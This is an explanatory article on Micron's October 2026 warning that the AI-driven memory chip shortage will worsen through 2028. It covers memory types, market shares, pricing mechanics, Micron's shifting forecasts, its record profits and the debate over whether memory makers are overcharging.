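# Micron's October 2026 warning that the AI-driven memory shortage will worsen through 2028

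## Memory chips, their makers and how a shortage sets prices

Micron Technology, of Boise, Idaho, is the largest American maker of memory chips, which hold programs and data in computers, phones, cars and games consoles. On 30 September 2026 it reported record results, and its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said that memory and storage would be "much tighter" in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. By then prices had been rising for about eighteen months, largely because companies building data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) wanted more memory than the world's factories could make. Micron and two other companies sell nearly nine-tenths of the world's working memory, and a modest shortfall in that market can double the price.

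### What the chips do

A running computer keeps its programs and the data they are using in DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which is what most people mean by RAM. A DRAM chip stores each bit, a 0 or 1, as an electric charge in its own microscopic capacitor. DRAM is fast, but the charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second, and the contents are lost when the power goes off.

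NAND flash is slower than DRAM and cheaper per bit. It traps charge inside transistors, where it stays for years without power, so NAND is used in solid-state drives (SSDs) and for storage in phones. The *FAQ* from DRAMeXchange, a long-established memory price service, lists versions that hold between one and five bits per cell. Micron uses "memory and storage" to mean DRAM and NAND.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of several DRAM chips stacked on top of one another. The stack sits right beside an AI processor, and a very wide connection between the two carries data quickly enough to keep the processor busy. Praveen Vaidyanathan, who runs Micron's cloud memory products, told Cutress (2026), in *Q&A with Micron’s VP and GM of Memory*, that every generation of HBM is more complex to manufacture and takes longer to produce. All other DRAM, whether for servers, PCs, phones or consoles,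 is called conventional DRAM. Most of it follows industry standards with numbered generations, such as DDR5, the current generation for PCs and servers, and its predecessor, DDR4.

These chips all begin on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Over several months, machines in a cleanroom, a factory space almost free of dust, build up layers of circuitry on the wafer to form hundreds of identical chips. In a second stage, the chips are tested, cut apart and packaged. To ship more bits, a maker can start more wafers, which eventually requires another cleanroom, or move to a newer process that fits more bits on each wafer. Contrary Research's *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional* puts Samsung's capacity in February 2026 at around 680,000 wafers a month and SK Hynix's at around 620,000.

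### Who makes them

Two market research firms, TrendForce and Counterpoint Research, estimate each maker's sales every quarter, and the table shows their figures for July to September 2026. The three large DRAM shares are TrendForce estimates reported in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). The share of CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, is a Counterpoint estimate reported in *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026) by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The NAND shares of Samsung, SK Hynix, Kioxia and YMTC come from Choi's *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (2026). The NAND shares of Micron and SanDisk are calculated from TrendForce revenue figures that the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *D램 이어 낸드도 AI 특수…내년 생산량 절반 선점*.

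| Maker | Country | Share of DRAM revenue | Share of NAND revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | South Korea | 37.8% | 28% |
| SK Hynix | South Korea | 28.7% | 19% |
| Micron | United States | 20.6% | about 14% |
| CXMT | China | about 9% | – |
| Kioxia | Japan | – | 15% |
| YMTC | China | – | 13% |
| SanDisk | United States | – | about 11% |

These are shares of revenue, so they depend on each maker's prices as well as its output. YMTC shipped 16% of the world's NAND bits in the quarter but earned only 13% of the revenue because, as Choi explains, it sells a cheaper mix of products with less for servers. The ranking is also unsettled. TrendForce (2025) had SK Hynix ahead of Samsung in DRAM a year earlier, with 33.2% against 32.6%.

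Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron each make both DRAM and NAND, so expanding one can leave less investment for the other. TrendForce's *Combined Revenue of Top Five NAND Flash Brands Rises 77% QoQ* (2026) reports that suppliers were prioritizing investment in DRAM and HBM, which held back new NAND capacity.

Micron's fiscal 2026 ended on 3 September 2026, so its quarters end about a month before the calendar quarters in the table, while its shortage forecasts use calendar years. Companies also publish two sets of results, one under US accounting rules (GAAP) and one that leaves out items such as pay in shares (non-GAAP). Micron's executives quote non-GAAP results unless they specify otherwise, according to its *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025).

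### Contract prices and spot prices

Memory is sold at contract prices and spot prices. Large buyers, such as PC brands and cloud companies, negotiate a contract price with the chipmaker for a set quantity over a set period. Smaller firms buy on the spot market, where brokers, distributors and memory module makers trade daily. DRAMeXchange quotes spot prices three times a day and estimates that the spot market accounts for only 5–10% of DRAM output, though that estimate is some years old.

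The gap between the spot and contract prices is a rough gauge of the market. Spot prices run above contract prices in a shortage, but in a glut they drop below them because sellers with too much stock will sell it even at a loss. On 17 June 2026, the common 8-gigabit (one-gigabyte) DDR4 chip cost $35.80 on the spot market, according to DRAMeXchange's *【Daily Express】DXI* (2026). Four months later, after further rises, the chip's contract price had reached only $27.50, a record, as TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reported in November.

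Because the spot market is thin, its prices can also mislead. In the spring of 2026, spot prices of 16-gigabit chips fell about 5% in a month, even though the shortage had not ended. It was the first fall in over a year, and it came as distributors in China cleared stock and some hoarders worried about a Google technique for compressing the data that AI models hold in memory. Tom's Hardware's *After jumping 2,200% over the last twelve months, DDR4 spot prices fall* contrasted the drop with TrendForce's forecast that contract prices would rise 58–63% in the same quarter.

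Published contract prices are a good guide to the direction of the market but a weaker one to what a particular cloud company pays, because the prices DRAMeXchange collects leave out special deals with strategic customers, which have multiplied. Traditional contracts fixed prices for six to twelve months, and quarterly renegotiation usually moved them by no more than about 10%. Early in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung and SK hynix shorten memory contracts*, the makers were replacing these with shorter agreements, some of which let them adjust the bill after delivery to match the market. By the middle of the year, the biggest buyers were signing multi-year contracts instead.

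### Why a small shortfall moves the price so far

Unlike producers in most industries, memory makers cannot raise output much within a year when prices rise. They run their factories at close to full capacity in good times, and cleanrooms take years to build (Lichtenberg, 2026, *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff*). Until new ones are ready, they can add output only by slowly converting existing lines to newer processes, which Micron expected to provide most of its DRAM growth in 2026.

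Buyers have almost as little flexibility. Servers and phones don't work without memory, and it has no substitute. A company with a warehouse of expensive processors waiting for memory will pay a great deal for it, because otherwise the company can't sell anything.

Some invented numbers show what follows. Suppose the world's factories make 90 chips a quarter and sell them at $10 each. Then a server builder raises its order by ten, and at the old price buyers want 100:

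| Buyer | Chips wanted | Most it would pay per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Server builder | 50 | $100 |
| Phone maker | 30 | $40 |
| Maker of expensive PCs | 10 | $30 |
| Maker of cheap PCs | 10 | $20 |

Supply is now 10% short of demand. No factory can make the other ten chips this quarter, so the buyers bid against one another for the 90 available. All four keep bidding at $12 and at $15. The maker of cheap PCs drops out when the price passes $20, which leaves enough chips for the other three. The price has doubled, and the makers' revenue has risen from $900 to a little over $1,800 for the same 90 chips. If the server builder then needs another ten, the price has to pass $30 before the next buyer drops out.

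The price here depends on how much it takes to make the least committed buyer leave, not on production cost. Economists describe this with the elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises 1%. If *e* is constant, a 10% shortfall multiplies the price by (1/0.9)^(1/*e*). With an elasticity of 1, the price rises 11%. With 0.2 it rises 69%, and with 0.1 it nearly triples. The doubling in the example corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.15.

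Companies that use memory chips worsen a shortage by ordering more than they need. Inventories usually cushion the first few months, but once they run low, every buyer has a reason to rebuild its own, and orders exceed what buyers will use. Some of the demand that chipmakers report at such times comes from fear of running out, and it can disappear quickly.

The recent NAND figures resemble the example. Choi found that in the third quarter of 2026, makers shipped 14% more bits than a year earlier and took in about five times as much money. That is roughly 4.4 times as much per bit. Part of this increase reflects a shift towards more expensive drives for data centres, so the prices of individual products rose by somewhat different amounts. Extra output explains very little of the rise in revenue.

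A small surplus can also make prices fall sharply, because each maker would rather cut its price than leave an expensive factory idle, and prices may have to fall a long way before buyers find a use for the extra chips. New factories take years to build, so a plant ordered at the height of a boom tends to open after the boom has ended, a pattern that SemiAnalysis' *Memory Model* also describes. Earlier booms ended this way, which is one reason to be careful with any forecast of a long shortage.

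### How the present shortage began

The contract price of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip was $1.36 in June 2023, deep in the last slump, according to Asia Business Daily's *DRAM Prices Fall for Third Consecutive Month*. It was about the same in March 2025. The price then rose steeply for four months in a row, including 50% in the last month, and reached $3.90 in July, according to Asia Business Daily's *DRAM Fixed Transaction Price Surges for Fourth Consecutive Month in July*.

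AI was only part of the reason at that stage. The large makers were phasing out DDR4 in favour of newer products, and customers who still depended on it rushed to buy the remaining supply. That September, Micron said supplies of the older chips were constrained and that the industry's decision to keep making them for longer was slowing the move to denser processes. It also said DRAM supply was tight across the industry.

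The shortage spread to current products in the autumn. Vaidyanathan told Cutress that AI use had surged as it got cheaper, and that data centre owners, after years of spending on AI processors, suddenly found they had too few of the ordinary servers that work alongside them. Vaidyanathan sells memory, but outside figures fit his account. TechRadar reported Counterpoint's finding that HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell in the third quarter of 2026, even though HBM revenue had nearly doubled, because conventional DRAM revenue grew faster.

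Buyers' anxiety also contributed to the price rises. That autumn OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a plan to obtain as many as 900,000 wafers a month from Samsung and SK Hynix. The announcement pushed prices up at once, though Contrary Research doubts that the two companies could supply that many much before 2029. DRAM stocks fell from nine and a half weeks' supply in July to three weeks' by early December. TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Dec. 2025* (2025) describes some makers cutting off particular customers, who then had to buy more expensive ready-made modules.

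The next table shows TrendForce's forecasts for conventional DRAM contract prices alongside worldwide DRAM revenue. The forecasts come from TrendForce, its price service DRAMeXchange, and reports by Tom's Hardware and Evertiq, including Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). The two revenue totals for 2025 are estimates based on the leading makers' sales and market shares.

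| Quarter | Forecast rise in contract prices over the quarter before | DRAM revenue |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | – | about $41 billion |
| October–December 2025 | 45–50% | about $54 billion |
| January–March 2026 | 90–95% | $97 billion |
| April–June 2026 | 58–63% | $155 billion |
| July–September 2026 | 13–18% | $193 billion |
| October–December 2026 | 10–15% | – |

TrendForce published most of these figures late in the quarter they covered, so they are closer to estimates than to predictions. Compounding the midpoints puts prices in the third quarter of 2026 at about 5.3 times their level a year earlier. That is close to the increase in the contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, which went from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, or 5.5 times as much, according to figures in TechRadar.

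Evertiq reported that by mid-2026 the makers' inventories were at historic lows and they were directing most of their new capacity to servers, so total shipments grew only modestly. Micron's average DRAM price rose about 60% in one quarter that spring. The average price across all DRAM later reached $1.90 per gigabit, compared with a once-normal 20 to 30 cents and a peak of about $1 for server modules in the 2018 boom. TechRadar rightly calls this comparison inexact.

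Memory prices have risen more slowly since the summer. According to TrendForce, as reported by Evertiq, price growth is slowing in the fourth quarter because long-term agreements now cap the price of nearly half the volume customers buy, and because PC and phone makers can hardly absorb further increases. TrendForce also expects shipments to grow. Price caps slow increases without adding chips, so the slowdown is weak evidence that supply is catching up with demand.

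## What Micron forecast, and how its forecast has moved

Mehrotra gave the warning in his prepared remarks on Micron's earnings call on 30 September 2026, before he and the chief financial officer, Mark Murphy, answered analysts' questions. Micron also posted both executives' prepared remarks online. Mehrotra expected conditions in memory and storage to be "much tighter in calendar 2027 and 2028 than they were in 2026", according to Swain (2026), in *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*. He said Micron had no "line of sight" to a balanced market, even with the new cleanrooms that the industry is planning.

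Mehrotra also put the warning more loosely, probably in reply to an analyst. Slashdot's *Micron Projects Tightening RAM Shortages Through 2028 As It Generates Record Profit* (2026) quotes him as seeing "greater tightness in the industry in 2027 and in 2028 versus 2026", without the "much". In his answers, he also said that Micron had already committed more than 75% of its 2027 output and that most talks with customers were now about 2028.

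Both versions of the warning refer to calendar years, but some translations do not. 鲍's Chinese report, *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%*, includes an AI-assisted translation of much of the call, in which Mehrotra refers in places to fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2028. Micron's fiscal years end around the start of September, so that reading would exclude the last four months of 2028 from the forecast. Those months matter because Micron expects a new NAND factory in Singapore to start production in the second half of 2028 and a second Idaho factory to follow at the end of the year. The translation's market outlook uses calendar years, as the English text does.

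### What "tighter" means

The memory market is tight when buyers want more memory at current prices than makers can ship. It gets tighter when demand grows faster than supply, even if supply is growing quickly.

In June 2026 Micron said that supply would improve gradually in 2028, and in September it said that 2028 would be much tighter than 2026. Both statements can be true if demand grows faster than supply. Suppose buyers want 120 chips this year and makers can ship 100, which meets 83% of demand. If supply then grows 20% and demand grows 30%, makers ship 120 chips next year but buyers want 156, so buyers as a group get more memory but only 77% of what they want.

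Mehrotra compared 2027 and 2028 with 2026, not with each other. Swain's and Slashdot's headlines describe the shortage as tightening "through 2028", which suggests each year will be worse than the last. Mehrotra's prepared sentence would also be true if the shortage peaked in 2027 and eased slightly in 2028. The table extends the example to both cases, with supply growing 20% in 2027 and 25% in 2028.

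| Year | Supply | Demand if it grows steadily | Share met | Demand if it surges early | Share met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | 120 | 83% | 120 | 83% |
| 2027 | 120 | 156 | 77% | 170 | 71% |
| 2028 | 150 | 203 | 74% | 195 | 77% |

Mehrotra's less precise comment that the environment was "only getting tighter" favours the steady path, but it describes the direction in autumn 2026 and is not much of a forecast for 2028.

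Micron expects the industry's shipments of DRAM and NAND, measured in bits, to grow by a percentage in the low-to-mid 20s in each of the next two years, according to a Tom's Hardware report that Slashdot quotes. At that rate, makers would ship about 50% more in 2028 than in 2026, so the shortage would worsen only if demand grew by more than that. Micron's warning therefore depends on demand growth, for which it gave no figure. If demand in the example grew only 15% a year while supply grew 24%, makers could meet 97% of demand in 2028 and the shortage would be nearly over.

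Micron also forecasts that HBM will grow faster than other DRAM until 2028, so buyers of conventional DRAM can expect less than the average increase.

### From December 2025 to September 2026

Micron's warnings have grown stronger over the past year. On 17 December 2025 it expected the market to stay tight "through and beyond calendar 2026", and supply to remain "substantially short of the demand for the foreseeable future". Micron explained in its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) that customers' plans for AI data centres had sharply raised demand forecasts within a few months. It had just raised its estimate of growth in server sales for 2025 from 10% to the high teens.

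In that document, Micron also switched from estimating demand to forecasting shipments. It estimated 2025 demand growth in the low 20s percent for DRAM and the high teens for NAND. For 2026 it forecast growth in shipments, which it said supply would limit. When factories sell everything they can make, shipments measure how much the industry can produce, but not how much more customers would have bought.

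On the 18 March 2026 call, Mehrotra said that a lack of DRAM and NAND was holding back demand for both AI and traditional servers, according to the transcript in AllMind's *Q2 2026 Micron Technology Inc Earnings Call*. He expected server unit sales to grow by a low-teens percentage in 2026. By September Micron had raised that forecast to the high teens, partly because memory per server was increasing slightly less than the company had expected.

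In its June call, Micron extended its forecast of tight conditions by a year, to "beyond calendar 2027", according to AllMind's *Q3 2026 Micron Technology Inc Earnings Call*. Mehrotra said supply should improve gradually in 2028. Micron's first new Idaho factory is due to produce its first wafers in mid-2027, and a new factory's output becomes significant only some quarters after that. But he also said, three months before the remark made headlines, that Micron could not see when supply would catch up with demand.

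Until September, Micron had said that the shortage would continue. It then said that the next two years would be much worse than 2026, because demand had strengthened further since June. The outlook for new supply was much the same. Two weeks before the results, Liang (2026) reported in *Micron* that company executives had warned that meaningful new supply might not begin to arrive until 2028.

The next table lists these forecasts alongside Micron's estimates of industry shipments in 2026. The June estimates come from a summary by Dolphin Research, and the September ones from 鲍.

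| Call | Micron's outlook for the shortage | Growth in DRAM bits shipped, 2026 | Growth in NAND bits shipped, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Lasts through and beyond 2026 | about 20% | about 20% |
| June 2026 | Lasts beyond 2027 | low to mid 20s | about 20% |
| September 2026 | 2027 and 2028 much tighter than 2026 | mid-20s | low 20s |

Micron raised its supply estimate over the same nine months in which its warnings got stronger. Its demand forecast must have risen by more since December, because extra supply alone would have eased the shortage.

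None of these forecasts included an end date, so the later ones extend the earlier ones without contradicting them. The December forecast has held up well. TrendForce still considered the market undersupplied at the end of September 2026, and its estimates show contract prices rising in every quarter of the year. This is only weak evidence that Micron forecasts well, because it covers a single year and anyone who assumed the shortage would continue would also have been right. Micron also has an interest in being believed, because a customer who expects memory to be scarcer in 2028 has more reason to sign a long contract now.

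Other Micron executives have since given the same outlook. On 21 October the technology chief, Scott DeBoer, said supply and demand might stay out of balance for the next two years, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Sets 2027 DRAM and NAND Ramp Targets* (2026). In late November Kota Nosaka, president of Micron's Japanese subsidiary, said the DRAM market was likely to tighten further in 2027 and 2028.

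### How much demand goes unmet

In December 2025 Micron said it was falling short of customer demand in every market segment, but gave no figure. By March 2026 Mehrotra was saying that it could meet half to two-thirds of key customers' demand. In November Nosaka said it could supply about 50% of the DRAM that customers requested, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028* (2026).

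The drop to 50% fits a worsening shortage, but it is weak evidence of a trend because Mehrotra and Nosaka may have been counting different customers and products. Neither figure measures the shortfall across the industry, since a customer that gets half of its order from Micron may buy the rest from Samsung or SK Hynix.

Requests can also exceed needs, since buyers over-order in a shortage. If a company needs 100 chips, asks for 200 and receives 100, Micron has met 50% of the request but all of the need. Micron mentioned customers' additional requests among the demand trends behind its September outlook, so its forecast for 2027 and 2028 may also include some over-ordering.

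Prices give a rough check. With the elasticity of 0.15 from the earlier example, the fivefold rise in DRAM contract prices over the year to the third quarter of 2026 corresponds to a shortfall of about 22% at the old prices. Prices would have to rise about a hundredfold to close a 50% gap across the whole industry. The calculation is crude because the elasticity came from invented numbers and would probably change as prices rose. Even so, it is hard to believe that buyers worldwide would use twice as much DRAM at today's prices if they could get it.

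There is also an error in the other direction, because some buyers have already settled for less memory than they wanted. Swain cites a TrendForce report from July that cloud providers and server makers had moved some servers from 96- and 128-gigabyte memory modules to 32- and 64-gigabyte ones. If those smaller orders arrive in full, they count as demand met. Evidence from one buyer also supports the general picture. The server maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise has reported lead times of more than 40 weeks, according to EconoTimes.

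Micron did not say how large the shortage would be in bits in 2027 or 2028, and it did not forecast prices for those years. The closest it came was Murphy's guidance that gross margin in the quarter ending in early December 2026 would be the lowest of fiscal 2027. That suggests Micron does not expect prices to fall seriously before September 2027, although lower costs or a more profitable mix of products could also support the margin. The guidance does not cover 2028.

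"Much tighter" does not necessarily mean that prices will rise faster. Micron's DRAM prices rose by a high-teens percentage in the quarter to 3 September, far less than in the spring, even as its warnings about supply grew stronger.

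## How higher prices became record profit

In the fiscal quarter that ended on 3 September 2026, Micron's revenue was $54.23 billion, 379% more than a year earlier, and its net profit was $37.70 billion. The table compares that quarter and the full fiscal year with the same periods a year earlier. The 2026 figures come from 박 (2026), in *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*, and most of the earlier ones come from Micron's *Record fiscal Q4 and full-year revenue driven by AI data center growth* (2025).

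| | Fourth quarter, fiscal 2025 | Fourth quarter, fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.32 billion | $54.23 billion | $37.38 billion | $133.19 billion |
| Operating income | $3.65 billion | $43.75 billion | $9.77 billion | $99.34 billion |
| Operating margin | 32.3% | 80.7% | 26.1% | 74.6% |
| Net income | $3.20 billion | $37.70 billion | $8.54 billion | $84.97 billion |

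Fiscal 2025 was itself a record year for revenue, so the comparison does not start from a slump. A 379% rise means that quarterly revenue was nearly five times as large, as Evertiq correctly reports in the headline of *Memory boom* (2026). The headline of Wheatley's *Micron almost quadruples its revenue thanks to AI's insatiable demand* (2026) understates the quarterly increase and slightly overstates the annual one.

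Micron's gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying to make its products, was 87.0% on an adjusted (non-GAAP) basis and 86.8% under GAAP, compared with about 61% at the peak of the 2018 boom. Out of every $100 of sales, Micron spent about $13 on making the chips and $6 on research, administration and other running costs. Another $11 went to tax and smaller items, leaving $70 of profit.

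Nearly two-thirds of the revenue came from Micron's two data-centre units. The cloud memory unit, which sells to the largest cloud companies and handles HBM, brought in $16.28 billion, 3.6 times as much as a year earlier. The core data centre unit, which sells memory to server makers and storage to all data centres, grew much faster, with revenue rising from $1.58 billion to $18.00 billion and operating margin from 25% to 85%.

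HBM was probably not the main reason for the record margin, although 24/7 Wall St.'s *Micron Q4 2026 Earnings* (2026) credits it. Micron expects higher HBM prices in 2027 to narrow the profitability gap between HBM and conventional DRAM, which implies that conventional DRAM is currently more profitable. The core unit's growth also suggests this. HBM does contribute indirectly, because it uses wafers that could otherwise become conventional DRAM.

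Micron's operations also generated $44.0 billion in cash in the quarter, according to 鲍, up from $5.73 billion a year earlier. It had $33.2 billion left after capital spending. Operating cash flow was higher than net income partly because depreciation, the gradual write-down of factories and machines, reduces profit without using cash.

### Two forecasts mistaken for results

Two other numbers that have circulated as Micron's results for the quarter, a "record 86.25% gross margin" and a "$53 billion quarterly profit", come from its forecast for the following quarter.

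Micron expects revenue of $60–63 billion in the quarter ending in early December 2026, and an adjusted gross margin of about 86.25%, or 85.95% under GAAP. The adjusted margin would not be a record, since it is below the previous quarter's 87.0%. Multiplying 86.25% by $61.5 billion, the midpoint of the revenue forecast, gives a gross profit of $53.0 billion, which is almost certainly the source of the "profit" figure.

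That is a forecast of gross profit, before research, overheads and tax. In the quarter just finished, gross profit was about $47 billion and net income was $37.701 billion, or $32.87 a share, a figure that dpa-AFX's *Micron Technology Profit Climbs In Q4* (2026) also gives. For the next quarter, Micron forecast adjusted earnings of about $38.15 a share, which works out at roughly $44 billion.

### How much of the profit came from prices

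Micron's costs suggest that its revenue rose mainly because of higher prices rather than higher sales volume. In the same quarter a year earlier, its adjusted gross margin was 45.7%, according to *Micron Technology, Inc. Reports Results for the Fourth Quarter and Full Year*, so production costs were 54.3% of its $11.32 billion revenue, or $6.1 billion. In the latest quarter, they were 13% of $54.23 billion, or $7.0 billion. Costs rose about 15% while revenue rose to 4.8 times its former level.

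The margins also give an estimate of the price increase. If a chip costs *c* to make and sells for *p*, the gross margin is 1 − *c*/*p*. Cost fell from 54.3% of the price to 13.0%, so if *c* did not change, the price rose to 0.543/0.130, or about 4.2 times its earlier level.

Costs probably did change, because newer processes fit more bits on each wafer. MarketBeat (2026) reported in March that Micron's latest DRAM and NAND processes were due to supply most of its bits by mid-year. If the cost per bit fell, Micron must have shipped more bits for its $7.0 billion, and the price per bit rose by less than the simple calculation gives. The next table shows the results under three assumptions.

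| Assumed growth in bits shipped | Implied change in cost per bit | Price per bit, compared with a year earlier | Share of the extra gross profit due to price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | none | 4.2 times | 98% |
| 25% | down 8% | 3.8 times | 95% |
| 35% | down 15% | 3.5 times | 93% |

The middle row is close to Micron's estimate of growth in industry-wide DRAM shipments in 2026. The price figures are averages across everything Micron sells, so a shift towards more expensive products also counts as a price increase. Under all of the assumptions, higher prices account for more than 90% of the $42 billion increase in gross profit.

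Outside price estimates fit this result. TrendForce's forecasts put conventional DRAM contract prices at about 5.3 times their level a year earlier, and Choi's figures give a 4.4-fold rise in NAND revenue per bit. Micron's average is somewhat lower, perhaps because its quarter ended a month before the calendar quarter and its long-term contracts adjust slowly to the market. In *Micron postQ*, an S&P Global analysis of the previous quarter, Ansari and Garg (2026) also ranked exceptionally strong pricing first among the causes of Micron's record results, ahead of HBM sales.

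Even the modest growth in volume was probably due in part to a longer quarter. Fiscal 2026 had 53 weeks, and if the extra week fell in the fourth quarter, as seems likely, it would have added nearly 8% to a normal quarter's sales. Revenue grew 30.8% from the previous quarter, while Micron's DRAM prices rose by a high-teens percentage and its NAND prices by about 30%. DRAM brings in most of the revenue, so the average price increase was around 20%, which leaves about 9% for volume. The extra week could account for nearly all of that.

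Price increases now raise the margin much less than they did at the start of the boom. Micron's gross margin reached 75% in the quarter to February 2026. With unchanged costs, prices had to rise about 2.2-fold to lift it from 45.7% to 75%, then nearly double again to lift it to 87%. The second increase added only 12 percentage points, compared with 29 for the first. MarketBeat reported that Murphy, the finance chief, had warned investors of this effect in February. He also credited a cheaper manufacturing process, tight control of spending, higher volumes and a more valuable mix of products. Those improvements are real, but with costs of $7 billion, they can explain little of the $42 billion increase.

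By the same arithmetic, the margin would be slow to signal a downturn. If Micron's prices halved and nothing else changed, its gross margin would still be 74%, far above its level in any earlier boom, but its gross profit would fall by 57%. Prices would have to drop by about three-quarters to return the margin to its summer 2025 level.

### Why Micron expects a lower margin next quarter

Neither 鲍 nor 박 gives a reason for the expected dip in gross margin to 86.25%. At the midpoint of the forecast, the cost of goods sold would rise 20%, from $7.0 billion to $8.5 billion, while revenue would rise 13%. A general fall in prices is an unlikely cause, because TrendForce expects conventional DRAM contract prices to rise another 10–15% between October and December.

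A larger share of HBM would explain the dip better, since HBM costs more to make and has earned a lower margin. Starting up new production lines would also raise costs. But if Micron's average price rose even 8%, volume would grow only about 5%, and the cost per bit would have to rise by around 14% in three months. That seems too fast, so part of the dip may be caution.

Micron's record of beating its own forecasts supports that reading:

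| Fiscal quarter | Revenue forecast (midpoint) | Revenue reported |
|---|---|---|
| First, to November 2025 | $12.5 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Third, to late May 2026 | $33.5 billion | about $41.5 billion |
| Fourth, to 3 September 2026 | $50 billion | $54.2 billion |

In June, Micron had forecast a fourth-quarter gross margin of about 86%, one percentage point below the actual result. Dolphin Research noted that this forecast already assumed price increases would slow markedly.

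Murphy expects the margin to reach its fiscal 2027 low in the December quarter and then rise gradually, according to 钛媒体's *美光科技CFO：2027财年第一财季收入将达615亿美元*. HBM may be one reason for his confidence. Micron has already signed contracts for most of its 2027 HBM supply at much higher prices, which should begin to show in its results the following quarter. These contracts make the forecast firmer, although HBM is only part of what Micron sells.

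Micron's shares barely moved after the results, even though quarterly revenue was 6.4% above analysts' average estimate and the midpoint of its forecast for the next quarter was about 8% above their estimate. According to 24/7 Wall St., Micron had now beaten estimates of earnings per share for eight quarters in a row, so many shareholders had probably expected it to do so again. A memory maker's value also depends on how long its profits last, which is hard to judge from one good quarter.

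### What Micron plans to do with the money

Micron intends to return more cash to shareholders from 9 December 2026, mostly by buying back its own shares. Buybacks give each remaining share a larger claim on the company's profits. Murphy said Micron expects, over time, to pay out all of its excess cash, meaning cash it does not need for investment or reserves.

The date comes from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law under which the US government subsidizes chip factories. Micron signed its final agreement under the act on 9 December 2024 and plans to increase payouts starting on the second anniversary. The timing suggests that the agreement limits buybacks for its first two years.

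On the *Q3 2026 Micron Technology Inc Post-Earnings Call* in June, an analyst estimated that Micron could buy back a tenth of its shares in 2027 if its free cash flow grew from about $30 billion a quarter. Free cash flow in the summer quarter was slightly more than $30 billion. Micron had finished the spring with $30.2 billion of cash and investments, after repaying $4.4 billion of debt.

Micron will need some of this money for capital spending, which it plans to be about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 and more in the second, largely on new factory buildings. It had also announced the buyback plan in June, which may be another reason the shares did not react in September.

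Memory companies have the most cash for buybacks when their profits are high, which tends to be when their shares are expensive. If the shortage lasts as long as Micron forecasts, buying back shares in 2027 may turn out well for the shareholders who stay. If prices collapse, Micron will have spent money it could have used to get through the slump.

### Are the makers overcharging?

Micron's customers paid for these profits. On 13 October 2026 one of them, Tesla chief executive Elon Musk, wrote on X that some memory makers' terms for future supply were close to "extortionate". He exempted Micron, calling its approach to future prices reasonable, and added that customers would not forget how the others had treated them. 黃 (2026), in *暗中對兩韓廠開砲？*, reports that Musk did not name the companies he was criticizing. The obvious targets are the other two large DRAM makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, as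 快科技 (2026) also concluded in *马斯克：某些内存厂商定价简直是在勒索*.

Musk was replying to a post about a JPMorgan forecast that put the shortfall in memory supply at 20% in 2026, 19% in 2027 and 15% in 2028. By that estimate, the shortage would ease slightly over the next two years but remain severe enough to keep memory makers in a strong bargaining position.

Musk has interests on both sides of the comparison. Tesla's cars and the data centres of his AI company, xAI, need a great deal of memory. In July he thanked Micron for reserving several years of supply for Tesla on reasonable terms, even as he called memory prices crazy. Micron had therefore already given him a deal when he praised it, and criticizing the other two in public might help him get better terms from them. According to Li (2026), in *Elon Musk points to China's 2028 DRAM supply surge*, he also expects more competition from a surge in Chinese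 memory production by 2028.

Judging by its results, Micron does not seem to be charging much less than it could. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk calls out memory makers over 'extortionate' chip pricing* contrasts Musk's praise for Micron with the company's margins of about 90% on consumer memory. Both can be right, because Musk was writing about offers for future supply and the margin comes from past sales. Micron may also give large, committed customers such as Tesla better prices than others.

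The makers' main defence is that they do not really choose the price. In *Musk's criticism of Samsung, SK's memory chip pricing* (Lee, 2026), Jim Handy, a veteran memory analyst at Objective Analysis, says that a supplier charging less than its competitors would quickly sell out to the first buyers and have nothing left for the rest. A lower price would not create more chips. If the makers in the earlier example had held the price at $10, buyers would still have been ten chips short, and anyone who got more than they needed could have resold the extra chips at a profit.

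Handy's argument explains why a discount can't end a shortage, but it doesn't answer two parts of the complaint. A maker can choose who gets its cheaper chips, as Micron apparently did with Tesla, instead of selling to whoever arrives first. The argument also takes the number of chips as given, although the high price also reflects how many factories the three large makers decided to build in earlier years.

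Some of those decisions were understandable at the time. Micron lost about $5.8 billion in fiscal 2023, during the last slump. Murphy said in February that ample NAND supply from late 2022 had led Micron to run its factories below capacity and slow its move to newer processes. Memory makers cite this history to argue that they need high returns in good years to cover losses in bad ones and to pay for factories that take years to earn anything.

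The argument justifies healthy profits, but not profits on this scale. Micron's net income in the latest quarter was more than six times its loss for all of fiscal 2023, and it had $33.2 billion of free cash flow left after paying for that quarter's investment. If its prices had been 40% lower, with the same output and a tax rate of 15%, operating cash flow would have fallen by about $18 billion, to roughly $26 billion. That is still twice the average quarterly capital spending Micron plans for the first half of fiscal 2027. Cash therefore does not limit its building programme at present, and Micron could fund its current plans at much lower prices. High prices do give memory makers a reason to expand, however, and a price cap would weaken that incentive.

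In July, Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Group, the parent of memory maker SK Hynix, called memory prices "abnormally high" and said they had to come down for the chipmakers' own sake (Morales, 2026, *Memory chip boss admits RAM prices are 'abnormally high'*). He proposed increasing supply and was considering a chip plant in the United States.

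## Why AI data centres need more memory

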